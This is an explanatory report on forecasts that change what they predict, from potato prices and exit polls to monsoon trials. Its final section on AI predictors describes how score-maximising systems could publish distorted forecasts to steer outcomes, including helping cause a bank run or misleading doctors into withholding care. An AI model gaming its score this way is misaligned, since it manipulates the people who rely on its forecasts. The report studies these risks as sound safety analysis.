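This forecast differs from the one the agency would make in private. If the agency publishes nothing and farmers expect last year's price of 240, the price will be 180. But if it published 180 before planting, farmers would plant fewer potatoes and the price would rise to 210, making the forecast wrong. If the agency waits until after planting, farmers can no longer react, so 180 is the right number to publish.

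The general result needs only two conditions. The price must stay within fixed limits, here 0 and 300, and R must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the price jump. If the agency forecasts 0, the price can't be below the forecast, and if it forecasts 300, the price can't be above it. As the forecast rises from 0 to 300, the price goes from at or above the forecast to at or below it, so without jumps the two must be equal somewhere. When a forecaster predicts many prices together, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, instead.

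An all-or-nothing reaction, like the Covid distancing rule described earlier, breaks the second condition. Suppose planting is now fixed, but the government allows imports only if the forecast price is above 200. The price is 150 with imports and 250 without them, so any forecast the agency publishes will be wrong.

If the government phases imports in as the forecast price rises, a self-consistent forecast exists again. Suppose imports begin at a forecast of 190 and increase evenly to their maximum at 210. A forecast of 200 leads to half the imports and a price of 200. But this forecast is very hard to find by trial and error. A forecast of 201 leads to a price of 195, a forecast of 195 leads to 225, and a forecast of 225 leads to 150. An agency that kept publishing the latest result as its next forecast would move further from 200.

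### Objections to the proof

People's decisions are often all or nothing, such as whether to vote for a candidate. The cosmologist John Barrow argued in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a philosophical critique, also argues that Simon misapplied the theorem.

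The objection is correct about exact forecasts, but it matters little in practice when many people decide separately. If 1,000 farmers each switch crops at a different forecast price, and each switch moves the price by 10 cents, the price changes in steps of 10 cents, so some forecast must be within 10 cents of the result. Large jumps occur when many people share a cutoff or when one powerful institution has one, as with the import rule. Forecasters should therefore worry mainly about official thresholds rather than individuals' yes-or-no choices.

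Knowing R is a more serious difficulty. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole model, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the farmers believe the agency and the rest expect last year's 240, the self-consistent forecast is 192 instead of 200. A self-consistent forecast can exist mathematically even if nobody has the information to calculate it. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension of the theory to farm prices, in which imperfect public forecasts prevent the price from ever settling.

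Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question of whether a correct public forecast can exist to uncertain markets, where forecasts can only be right statistically. He found that such a forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Imitation and several self-consistent forecasts

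The potato farmers do the opposite of what they expect other farmers to do, because a high price attracts them only if they expect few others to plant. Palacio-Vera calls such people "hermits", a group that also includes drivers avoiding a jam. "Trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, copy what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera finds that if a group has enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters don't know how much people believe them.

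Trackers can produce several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a town plans its first evening market and publishes a forecast of the share of its traders who will come. Traders want to come only if the market is busy. If the forecast is 30% or less, 10% of those who respond to it will come. If it is 70% or more, 90% will. Between 30% and 70%, that share rises by 2 percentage points for each percentage point in the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are all self-consistent.

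The 50% forecast is unstable, because publishing 51% would lead to 52%. The other two forecasts are stable, and the traders would much prefer the busy market.

More than one forecast can be self-consistent only if people sometimes respond more than one for one. If each extra point in a continuous forecast always raised the outcome by less than a point, the outcome could equal the forecast at only one value. Lead time matters because it determines how many people can respond. Suppose that half of the traders who hear too late to change their plans will come anyway.

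| Traders with time to respond | Largest change in attendance per point of forecast | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 points | 50% |
| 75% | 1.5 points | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| 100% | 2 points | 10%, 50%, 90% |

A longer lead time increases the error of a badly chosen forecast. It also gives the town three correct forecasts to choose from, instead of the one it has with a short lead time, and the town's choice helps decide whether the market succeeds.

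Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study a problem in which people face a shared risk and each decides whether to help prevent it. They show that a forecaster who looks only for stable, accurate predictions can, with high probability, bring about the lowest total welfare. They get better results by giving the forecaster a model of how people behave and letting it trade some accuracy for welfare, but they assume that the model is known.

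### Why influence can fall at long lead times

So far, longer lead times have mostly given forecasts more influence, because more people have time to act. But people must also be willing to act. A builder may trust a forecast of next year's housing market but ignore one for ten years ahead.

We can include this by multiplying each group's term in the model from step two by w(L), the share of the group's members who would act on a forecast with lead time L. In this invented example, builders would complete 0.5 extra homes for every extra home in the forecast if all of them had time and were willing to respond.

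| Lead time | Have time to respond | Willing to act on it | Influence S(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 80% | 0.02 |
| 1 year | 40% | 70% | 0.14 |
| 3 years | 90% | 40% | 0.18 |
| 10 years | 100% | 5% | 0.025 |

Influence is greatest at three years, when most builders have time to react and many still believe the forecast. The last row assumes that newer forecasts will have replaced this one before the builders start work. If the builders still remembered and trusted it seven years later, it could have as much influence as a three-year forecast.

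Distrust of distant forecasts is often reasonable, as the errors of the 20-week Covid forecasts show. In the model that Góis and colleagues use, people decide whether to trust predictions based on their past accuracy, so a forecaster who is usually wrong at long range would gradually lose influence at that range.

Other people may also cancel a forecast's effect if they have enough time. For example, in Svensson's model, with inflation at 2%, normal output and the values used earlier, a published forecast of high inflation might prompt firms to raise prices by an extra 1 percentage point within the year. The bank doesn't expect this, but it responds as soon as it sees the higher inflation.

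| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Output compared with normal | Normal | 2% below | Normal |

The forecast raises inflation by 1 point for two years and has no effect on it in the third. It still does harm, because the bank has to cause a temporary fall in output to undo its effect on inflation. A forecaster who looked only at inflation in year 3 would conclude that the forecast had done nothing. A three-year lead time doesn't guarantee that the effect will be gone by year 3. If the firms waited until then to raise their prices, the bank would have no time to respond. A bank that also cared about output would let the effect fade more slowly.

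Unrelated events can reduce the share of an outcome's variance that a distant forecast accounts for, without reducing S(L). Suppose S(L) is 0.2 at every lead time and forecasts typically vary by 1 unit. If other causes typically move the outcome by 1 unit, the forecasts account for about 4% of its variance. If other causes move it by 5 units, the share falls below 0.2%. An unforeseen virus variant, for example, can make the effect of an earlier projection far harder to find in the data, even if the projection prevented as many infections as it would have without the variant.

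A forecast's influence may not always rise with its lead time, but a forecast for ten or thirty years ahead can still matter. Some decisions need such distant forecasts because they involve building things that will last for decades. In 2003 the British government forecast that air travel would grow to between two and three times its level by 2030, and it supported new runways at Stansted and Heathrow partly for that reason. More runways would have allowed more flights, which could have helped make the forecast come true. But local opposition, court cases, a recession and changes of government followed, and neither runway exists yet.

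## Testing whether a forecast moved its target

Nobody knows how much the British government's 2003 forecast changed air travel, because there is no record of the same years without it. To measure a forecast's influence, a researcher needs an estimate of what would have happened without the forecast, which a record of forecast accuracy can't provide.

### Why accuracy can't settle the question

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A successful warning makes its prediction less likely to come true. If a model predicts that half of a water company's pumps will fail this month, engineers replace the worn parts and few pumps fail. The numbers below are invented.

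| | Forecast | What happened | What would have happened without the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who watch the video | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Pumps that fail | 50% | 5% | 50% |

Only the pump forecast correctly described what would have happened without it, even though it looks terrible and the video forecast looks perfect. Ordinary records don't contain the last column.

### The identification problem

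*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that, in general, statistics can't show whether a forecast influenced the outcome when the forecast is a fixed function of inputs that also drive the outcome. A statistical test would check whether outcomes were higher after higher forecasts when everything else was the same. But two cases with the same inputs always get the same forecast, so the data never show what a different forecast would have done.

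Suppose a forecaster always publishes f = 2x, where x is some input, and the outcome y always turns out to be 2x. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly:

| Explanation | Formula | Effect of adding 1 to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast has no influence | y = 2x | None |
| The forecast has some influence | y = x + 0.5f | y rises by 0.5 |
| The forecast determines the outcome | y = f | y rises by 1 |

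More records of the same kind would not help choose between them. The forecaster needs to know E[Y | X = x, do(F = f)], the average outcome in cases with input x if someone sets the forecast to f. The records give this for only one value of f at each x.

The gap matters once the forecaster changes the model. Suppose each one-unit increase in the forecast changes the outcome by α units, and someone trains a new model on x and y without allowing for this. The new model's average squared error will rise by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If α is 0.5 and the forecasts change by 4 units, the squared error rises by 4.

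The paper describes three situations in which records can reveal the influence:

- **The forecasts contain some randomness.** A forecaster could add a small random amount to each one. If the amounts are always small, the data show only what small changes do.
- **The forecasts fall into categories.** A researcher can compare people just above and just below a cutoff, as with the Wisconsin schools in step four. Without further assumptions, this gives the effect only near the cutoff.
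- **The forecasting formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the inputs.** If x affects y in a straight line but the forecast depends on x², any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast. A researcher has to be confident that the direct effect really is a straight line.

In simulations based on American census data, a model that used the old forecasts as an extra input still predicted well when the forecasts changed, if one of these conditions held. When none did, the extra input made its predictions worse. All three approaches also require a record of the forecasts, which many datasets lack.

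Randomness is the most reliable of the three, but it can be costly or illegal. A lender that randomised its forecasts of default would in effect charge people random interest rates, which regulators don't allow.

### French voters who already knew the result

A change in French law came close to a randomised experiment. Until 2005, all of France voted for president on the same Sunday. At 8 p.m. in Paris, television channels announced very accurate estimates based on exit polls and early counts. In the final round of 2002, they gave Jacques Chirac 82.1%, compared with an official result of 82.2%. Polling stations were still open in the French territories to the west, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, so people there could learn who had won before they voted. The reform moved voting in those territories to Saturday, before anyone knew the mainland result.

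*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared turnout in five western territories with turnout in four eastern ones, where the timing of the vote did not change.

| | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories | 46% | 65% | 19 points |
| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% | 9 points |

The rise in the east is an estimate of how much turnout in the west would have risen without the reform. The two rises differ by 10 points on these rounded figures, and Morton and colleagues estimate that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 points. When they add the mainland and all the presidential elections from 1981 to 2012, their estimates range from 6 to 18 points, depending on how they allow for long-term trends and the size of each area.

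The researchers also looked at parliamentary elections, where the mainland result doesn't decide who will represent a voter in Martinique. If something else had raised turnout in the west after 2005, turnout should have risen in these elections too. They found no significant change, but the main estimate was 4 points with a standard error of 5, so the check can't rule out a fairly large effect from another cause. There were also only five western territories.

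Morton and colleagues also report a bandwagon effect, in which people who knew the result were more likely to vote for the winner. The evidence is much weaker. It comes from comparing how closely western votes followed the winner's mainland lead before and after the reform, and the data include only two presidential elections after it. In those two elections, each extra point of mainland lead went with a western lead about four points smaller. That probably reflects the candidates more than the loss of exit polls.

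The exit polls affected turnout in the western territories but almost certainly not who became president. Voters there make up about 1.5% of the electorate. In ten of the twelve rounds from 1981 to 2012, the margin between the candidates elsewhere was larger than the number of people registered in the west, so western votes could not have changed the result.

A later study, *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*, found a smaller effect. During the second round, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while French polling stations were still open. The study compared turnout at different times of day and found a fall of around 3 to 4 percentage points after publication.

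### Forecasts of the chance of winning

Before an election, newspapers often publish a candidate's chance of winning. In one experiment in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested the effect of such forecasts by showing Americans a forecast of a hypothetical race, either as shares of the vote or as a chance of winning. A small lead in votes can mean a very high chance of winning, and people who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win.

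In another experiment, participants played a game in which voting for their side cost them money. They voted less often when the forecast gave one side a high chance of winning, but forecasts of vote shares had no clear effect. Because the forecasts were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the form of a forecast can affect the decision to vote. It is weaker evidence about how many people would stay at home in a real election, where voting is also a habit and a duty.

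### Monsoon forecasts in 250 villages

Farmers in much of India wait for the monsoon before planting. A late start usually means a worse season, so farmers who expect a late start invest less. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forecast of the start date changes what farmers do. In May 2022 they surveyed about 1,240 households in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. They offered a forecast to a randomly chosen group of villages and insurance against a late monsoon to another, and left the rest as a control group.

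The forecast came out about 40 days before the rains, early enough for farmers to change their crops or the amount of land they planted, though it could not affect the rain itself. It correctly predicted that the rains would start in mid-June, as in an average year.

Before giving out the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across a calendar to show when the monsoon might arrive. Two to four weeks later, beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than in the control villages. The effect on planting depended on what each farmer had expected:

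| Farmer's earlier expectation | What the forecast meant | Land planted | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start | Worse than expected | −22% | −9% (not significant) |
| Average start | As expected | −3% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| Late start | Better than expected | +21% (borderline) | +31% |

These effects roughly cancel when averaged over all farmers, so a researcher who compared only average planting in villages with and without the forecast would have concluded that the forecast had no effect.

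Changes in the harvest were harder to interpret, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that researchers should test a forecast's value to farmers by whether it changes their decisions, not by one season's yields or profits. A cautious farmer might respond to a forecast of possible drought by buying hardy seed that yields less in a normal year. If the year is normal, the harvest will be smaller even though the choice was sensible. Decisions are also easier to measure precisely, because harvests also depend on floods and pests. The argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast.

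The Telangana study covers one season, in which the forecast was right. More than 85% of the farmers offered the forecast took it, and it came through a research institute that many farmers in the area trust. They also learned that it had been correct in 37 of the past 50 years. A forecast without a trusted source and a known track record might have had less influence.

Other trials have found less evidence of an effect. The Innovation Commission (2025) describes one in Colombia, where text messages about weather and prices seemed to reduce farmers' labour costs, though the estimate was imprecise. Similar messages in the Indian state of Maharashtra did not change farmers' behaviour.

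### The AI monsoon forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the local start of the rains to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken and colleagues built the forecasting system, which combines two AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers already know. In one region where the rains had not begun by 26 June, past start dates alone gave a 9% chance that they would begin the following week. Taking into account that they hadn't begun yet raised this to 42%. Farmers can already see that the rains haven't begun, so they would learn little from a forecast of 42%.

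How these forecasts changed farmers' decisions is still unclear. PxD, a non-profit that sends farming advice to mobile phones, describes a trial in the state of Odisha in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. The state government could not call farmers everywhere, so it randomly chose 57 administrative blocks to receive recorded voice calls. Another 61 blocks did not get calls, though Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, gives 60. Researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers, but neither description includes results.

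Farmers in all the blocks were due to receive the ministry's text messages, so the trial can measure only what the calls added. Its results, when they appear, won't show the full effect of the forecasts.

In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* reports that the department issues them every Wednesday for 3,196 blocks, up to four weeks ahead, and will gradually add other regions. If the department chose at random which places to add first, researchers could compare them with the places still waiting.

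### A test that a forecaster can run

In this invented example, a company forecasts how full the main car park in each of several thousand towns will be at noon. Drivers who expect a full car park go elsewhere. The company could measure its influence like this:

1. **Fix the forecasts.** Make each forecast at noon the day before, store it and don't update it. If the company updated forecasts before releasing them, those with shorter lead times would also be more accurate, and it could not separate the two effects.
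2. **Randomise the release.** Assign each town at random to a release one day, two hours or ten minutes before noon, or just after noon. Forecasts released after noon can't affect the result, so those towns form the comparison group. Withholding some forecasts completely would also work.
3. **Find out what drivers expected.** Survey a sample of drivers before the release, or use last week's figure as an estimate.
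4. **Record every outcome.** Include the towns where drivers saw no forecast in time. Their results can also help to train an AI forecaster.
5. **Compare the groups as assigned.** Keep a town in its group even if few drivers read the forecast, because towns where many people read it may differ in other ways.

The random release solves the identification problem, because two towns with the same inputs and the same forecast can now differ in whether drivers saw it. If drivers respond in proportion to how much the forecast differs from what they expected, then

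average outcome with the forecast − average outcome without it = S(L) × (forecast − drivers' expectation).

Suppose drivers expected the car park to be 70% full and the forecast is 80%:

| Release | Average share full at noon | Difference from comparison group | S(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after noon | 80% | | |
| 10 minutes before | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hours before | 79.2% | −0.8 points | −0.08 |
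| 1 day before | 78% | −2 points | −0.2 |

If drivers expected 90% instead, a forecast of 80% would attract more of them, and the day-ahead forecast would raise the figure by 2 points. The company should analyse these towns separately, because the two effects would cancel in an overall average, as they did in Telangana.

This test compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing, but the definition of an isolated target compares one published forecast with another. To test that directly, the company could randomly raise or lower its published forecasts by a few points. It should tell its users if it does this, because it would be publishing numbers it knew were slightly wrong.

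### How many cases the test needs

The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the size of the effect. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if there is one.

If σ is 10 points and δ is 2, n is 392, the number of towns the company needs in each group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number. Detecting the 0.8-point effect at two hours would take 2,450 towns per group, and detecting a 0.2-point effect would take 39,200. Influence usually falls as the lead time shortens, so it is hardest to measure at the short lead times where a forecaster most wants to show that the target is isolated.

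For the same reason, a test that finds no difference doesn't prove isolation. Even if a test with 400 towns per group found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.4 to 1.4 points. If the forecast differed from drivers' expectations by 10 points, S(L) could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.14. Narrowing that range to ±0.02 would take about 19,000 towns per group. The company should publish the range rather than claim that its forecasts have no influence.

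The company can use fewer towns if it compares forecast errors instead of raw outcomes. If the share full varies by 10 points but the forecast errors vary by only 5, about 100 towns per group are enough to detect a 2-point effect. This comparison is valid because the company fixed the forecasts before assigning the groups.

If a study samples m people in each village and outcomes within a village have a correlation of ρ, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as it would if the outcomes were independent. With five farmers per village and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 392 to 549 farmers per group, or about 110 villages.

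### When the test fails

A one-off event has only one outcome, so a forecaster cannot compare average outcomes with and without the forecast. A forecaster could withhold an election forecast from randomly chosen towns and compare their turnout with turnout elsewhere, but the country would still elect only one president. To conclude that the forecast changed the winner, the forecaster would also have to know how the people who stayed at home would have voted.

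Spillover between groups can bias the result in either direction. If drivers pass the forecast on to friends in the comparison group, the two groups become more alike and the effect looks too small. If drivers instead move from a car park with a forecast to one in the comparison group, the effect looks too large. For example, if a forecast lowers one car park's occupancy by 2 points and those drivers all go to a comparison car park of the same size, the measured difference is 4 points.

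Burlig and colleagues left some distance between the villages in their study to limit such leaks. They also surveyed neighbours who had not received the forecast and found no sign that these neighbours' beliefs had changed, though they couldn't rule out that neighbours copied crop choices or that prices shifted. In a 2024 trial of monsoon forecasts, PxD gave forecasts to a larger share of farmers in some sub-districts than in others. Researchers can therefore check for leaks among farmers who got no forecast by comparing those with many neighbours who did and those with few.

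Carry-over between forecasts causes a similar problem within a single town. If Monday's forecast still affects drivers on Tuesday, switching the town between groups every day distorts the comparison. The company could keep each town in the same group for several weeks, but it would then measure the combined effect of many forecasts instead of one.

Some warnings, such as tornado warnings, are too valuable to withhold for an experiment. Researchers can instead give a randomly chosen group something extra, such as the voice calls in Odisha, or compare places just above and just below the level of risk that triggers a warning. They can also study accidental failures of the warning system, provided that the cause of the failure doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. A storm that knocks out the phone network, for example, may also be more dangerous than one that doesn't.

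## Long-horizon AI predictors: what to ask, train on and publish

A company that forecasts how full car parks will be can test how its forecasts affect parking in thousands of towns and have the results the next day. Someone who asks an AI system whether two countries will sign a treaty by the end of 2036 must wait ten years for a single result. During those years, governments, journalists and other AI systems can act on the answer. Nobody can measure the answer's influence by experiment in time to use the result, so people have to limit that influence through what they ask, how they train the system and how they publish its answer.

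### How far ahead AI systems can forecast

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

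The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its own work, though its sample is small. Some of the AI systems' accuracy may also come from market prices. *The copier line* finds that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were shown.

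Other contests support the same conclusion. AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The people who enter it aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a newer comparison, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

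All of these results concern short lead times. The Cup covers four months, and the 297 scored questions in a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest ones. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

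Distant forecasts also depend increasingly on AI progress, which people and AI systems have both underestimated. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year.

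People still ask AI predictors about the distant future. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which Autocast, a new Metaculus tool, was asked how likely a war between the United States and China is and whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. AI forecasts already reach people with power. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, and some of its customers use its forecasts in trading decisions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes AI forecasts and the reasoning behind them alongside those of experts.

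### Training on questions that an answer can't change

Developers can improve an AI forecaster by testing it on the past. They give it only the information available on an earlier date, ask about an event that has since happened and compare its answer with the result. Hindustan Times notes that they can repeat this on the same question as often as they like, since they can wipe the system's memory, which they can't do with a human forecaster.

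An AI predictor's answer can't change a past event, such as an election held two years ago. It is also unlikely to change the outcome of a live tournament question, because these questions resolve within months and few people who could affect the outcome read the entries. But an answer about 2036 may reach people who have ten years to act on it.

The following invented example runs through the rest of this section. In December 2026 a government asks an AI system whether it will sign an arms-control treaty with a rival country by the end of 2036. If the government offers to allow inspections of its bases, the chance of a treaty is 76%. If it doesn't, the chance is 36%. Ministers are more willing to make the offer if they expect the talks to succeed, so after a published forecast of p, the probability that they make it is also p. The chance of a treaty is then

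R(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

If nobody publishes a forecast, the probability of an offer is 35%, which gives the treaty a 50% chance.

Suppose two AI systems could answer the question. One reports the probability it expects once its forecast is published. The other reports whichever number has the best expected score. They give identical answers on past questions, because an honest forecast has the best expected score when it can't affect the outcome, so a backtest can't distinguish them, however many questions it includes. It also can't reveal the 0.4 in the formula, because (as Schmitt showed for trading programs) old records contain no responses to a forecaster that didn't yet exist. The systems' answers differ only once they can affect the outcome, and by then the government may be relying on one of the systems.

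### Why the best-scoring forecast may be wrong

Developers usually grade forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score if the forecast can't affect the outcome. Squared error is one such rule. When the forecast does have influence, the expected squared error is

(p − R(p))² + R(p) × (1 − R(p)).

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the chance it leads to, so it is zero for a self-consistent forecast. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is and shrinks as the chance approaches 0% or 100%. A forecaster can change the second term for the treaty but not for an eclipse.

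| Published forecast | Chance of a treaty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.240 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, but 80% has the lowest expected error. It overstates the chance of a treaty by 12 points, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the overstatement adds.

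In this case the exaggeration makes a treaty more likely. If the chances with and without the offer were both 12 points lower, the self-consistent forecast would be 40% and the best-scoring one 20%. Publishing 20% would cut the chance of a treaty to 32%. The score rewards forecasts that make the outcome more certain, whether that outcome is peace or war.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this happens with every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. For each rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10%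 were common.

They also give a limit on the error for yes-or-no questions scored by squared error. If each extra point in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by at most S points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most S times its distance from 50%. For the treaty, the limit is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points, which is exactly the error in that example.

Their bank-run example is more alarming. In their formula for the chance of a run after each possible forecast, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, however, the best-scoring forecast is 100%. Publishing that forecast makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the self-consistent forecast of 10%. A newspaper whose AI system chose forecasts only to maximise its score would help to cause the run.

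A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a rule for yes-or-no questions that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as desired, if the forecaster knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence. They prove that no rule can do this in general for questions with three or more possible outcomes. This is a reason to ask whether the treaty will be signed rather than which of five versions the countries will choose.

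Boeken and colleagues propose removing the second term from the score by scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the chance it leads to. One way to estimate it uses two independent events that follow the same forecast and have the same chance of happening. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the results, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the product (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂) averages (p − R(p))², so a forecaster gains nothing by making the events more predictable. This could work for loan applicants or patients, but not for a single treaty, because there is no second event to compare.

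### How a predictor might come to steer

The calculation above assumes a system that picks its answer by working out the expected score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes four ways that developers could produce such a system even if they train only on old questions.

One is search, in which a system compares possible answers and chooses the one with the best expected score. Developers may build this in, or training may happen to produce it. If the system also has a good model of the world, that model will include the effects of its own answers.

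Another is selection between systems. Suppose a company sells two versions and drops the one with the worse record. Over many treaties like the one above, a version that always published the best-scoring forecast would have an average error of 0.232, and an honest one 0.240. The company would keep the first version, without anyone intending to reward influence. Customers could have the same effect by buying from whichever company's forecasts came true most often.

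The third route is generalisation. Training on history rewards "give the probability" and "give the answer that will score best" equally, so a system might learn either. Finally, developers might one day build powerful systems by a method other than gradually adjusting a network's parameters, and arguments about which behaviour today's training rewards would then no longer apply.

LawZero, an AI safety organisation, replies in *The Case for Scientist AI* with the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and, while playing for Brazil, makes sure that it does. The footballer can do this because players can affect the match. If developers grade a system only against a fixed set of records, and nothing in its training depends on what its forecasts cause, training never gives it a reason to steer events.

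This addresses the selection problem well inside a company, as long as the company also uses only past data to choose between versions, but customers could still make the same selection later. It addresses the generalisation problem less well. Training that never rewards steering doesn't penalise it either, so it wouldn't correct a system that had accidentally learned the wrong rule. Nobody has measured how often that happens in systems that forecast years ahead.

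Even a complete answer would deal only with the system's incentives. A predictor with no tendency to steer could correctly estimate that the treaty has a 50% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, but publishing that number would raise the chance to 56%. Each remedy below therefore needs to be judged on whether it removes the incentive to steer and, separately, on whether the published number is still right after people have read it.

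### Conditional forecasts

The conditional forecasts for the treaty are 76% with the offer and 36% without it. Both remain correct whatever ministers do after reading them, as in the Covid example at the start of the report.

Boeken and colleagues prove that, if forecasters know only which things can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. The forecast may affect the treaty by routes other than ministers' decision about inspections. The rival's president might read the 76% and hold out for better terms, or an opposition party might start a campaign against the talks. The chance of a treaty after an offer would then depend on the forecast. Ten years leaves plenty of time for such reactions, so this requirement is harder to meet at long lead times than at short ones.

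The listed actions can also be too vague. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecast can still influence what the diner orders. "Offer inspections" could similarly mean inspections of five bases or of fifty. Including every variation can make the list long, but Hudson shows that a reader can find the best option by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

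Conditional forecasts can also influence outcomes in a new way, because the reader uses them to choose an action. Hudson imagines an intensive care unit where patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the doctors give the extra care, and the 20% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16. Suppose the predictor instead puts the chance of dying with extra care at 95%. The doctors see no benefit and withhold it, so the false forecast is never tested. The predictor is graded only on its 90% forecast, which has an expected squared error of 0.09. It gets a better score by giving the false forecast, even though this raises the patients' chance of dying from 20% to 90%.

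Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out this conflict when there is a single predictor and the reader always takes the option that looks best. A reader who sometimes chose at random could expose false forecasts, but few doctors would withhold care at random. The conflict doesn't arise in every case. In the treaty example, the predictor's expected error is 0.18 if ministers make the offer and 0.23 if they don't, so it scores better by being honest. If the chance of a treaty without the offer were 10%, the second error would be 0.09, and the predictor would score better by misleading ministers about the offer.

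Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* adds that Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions.

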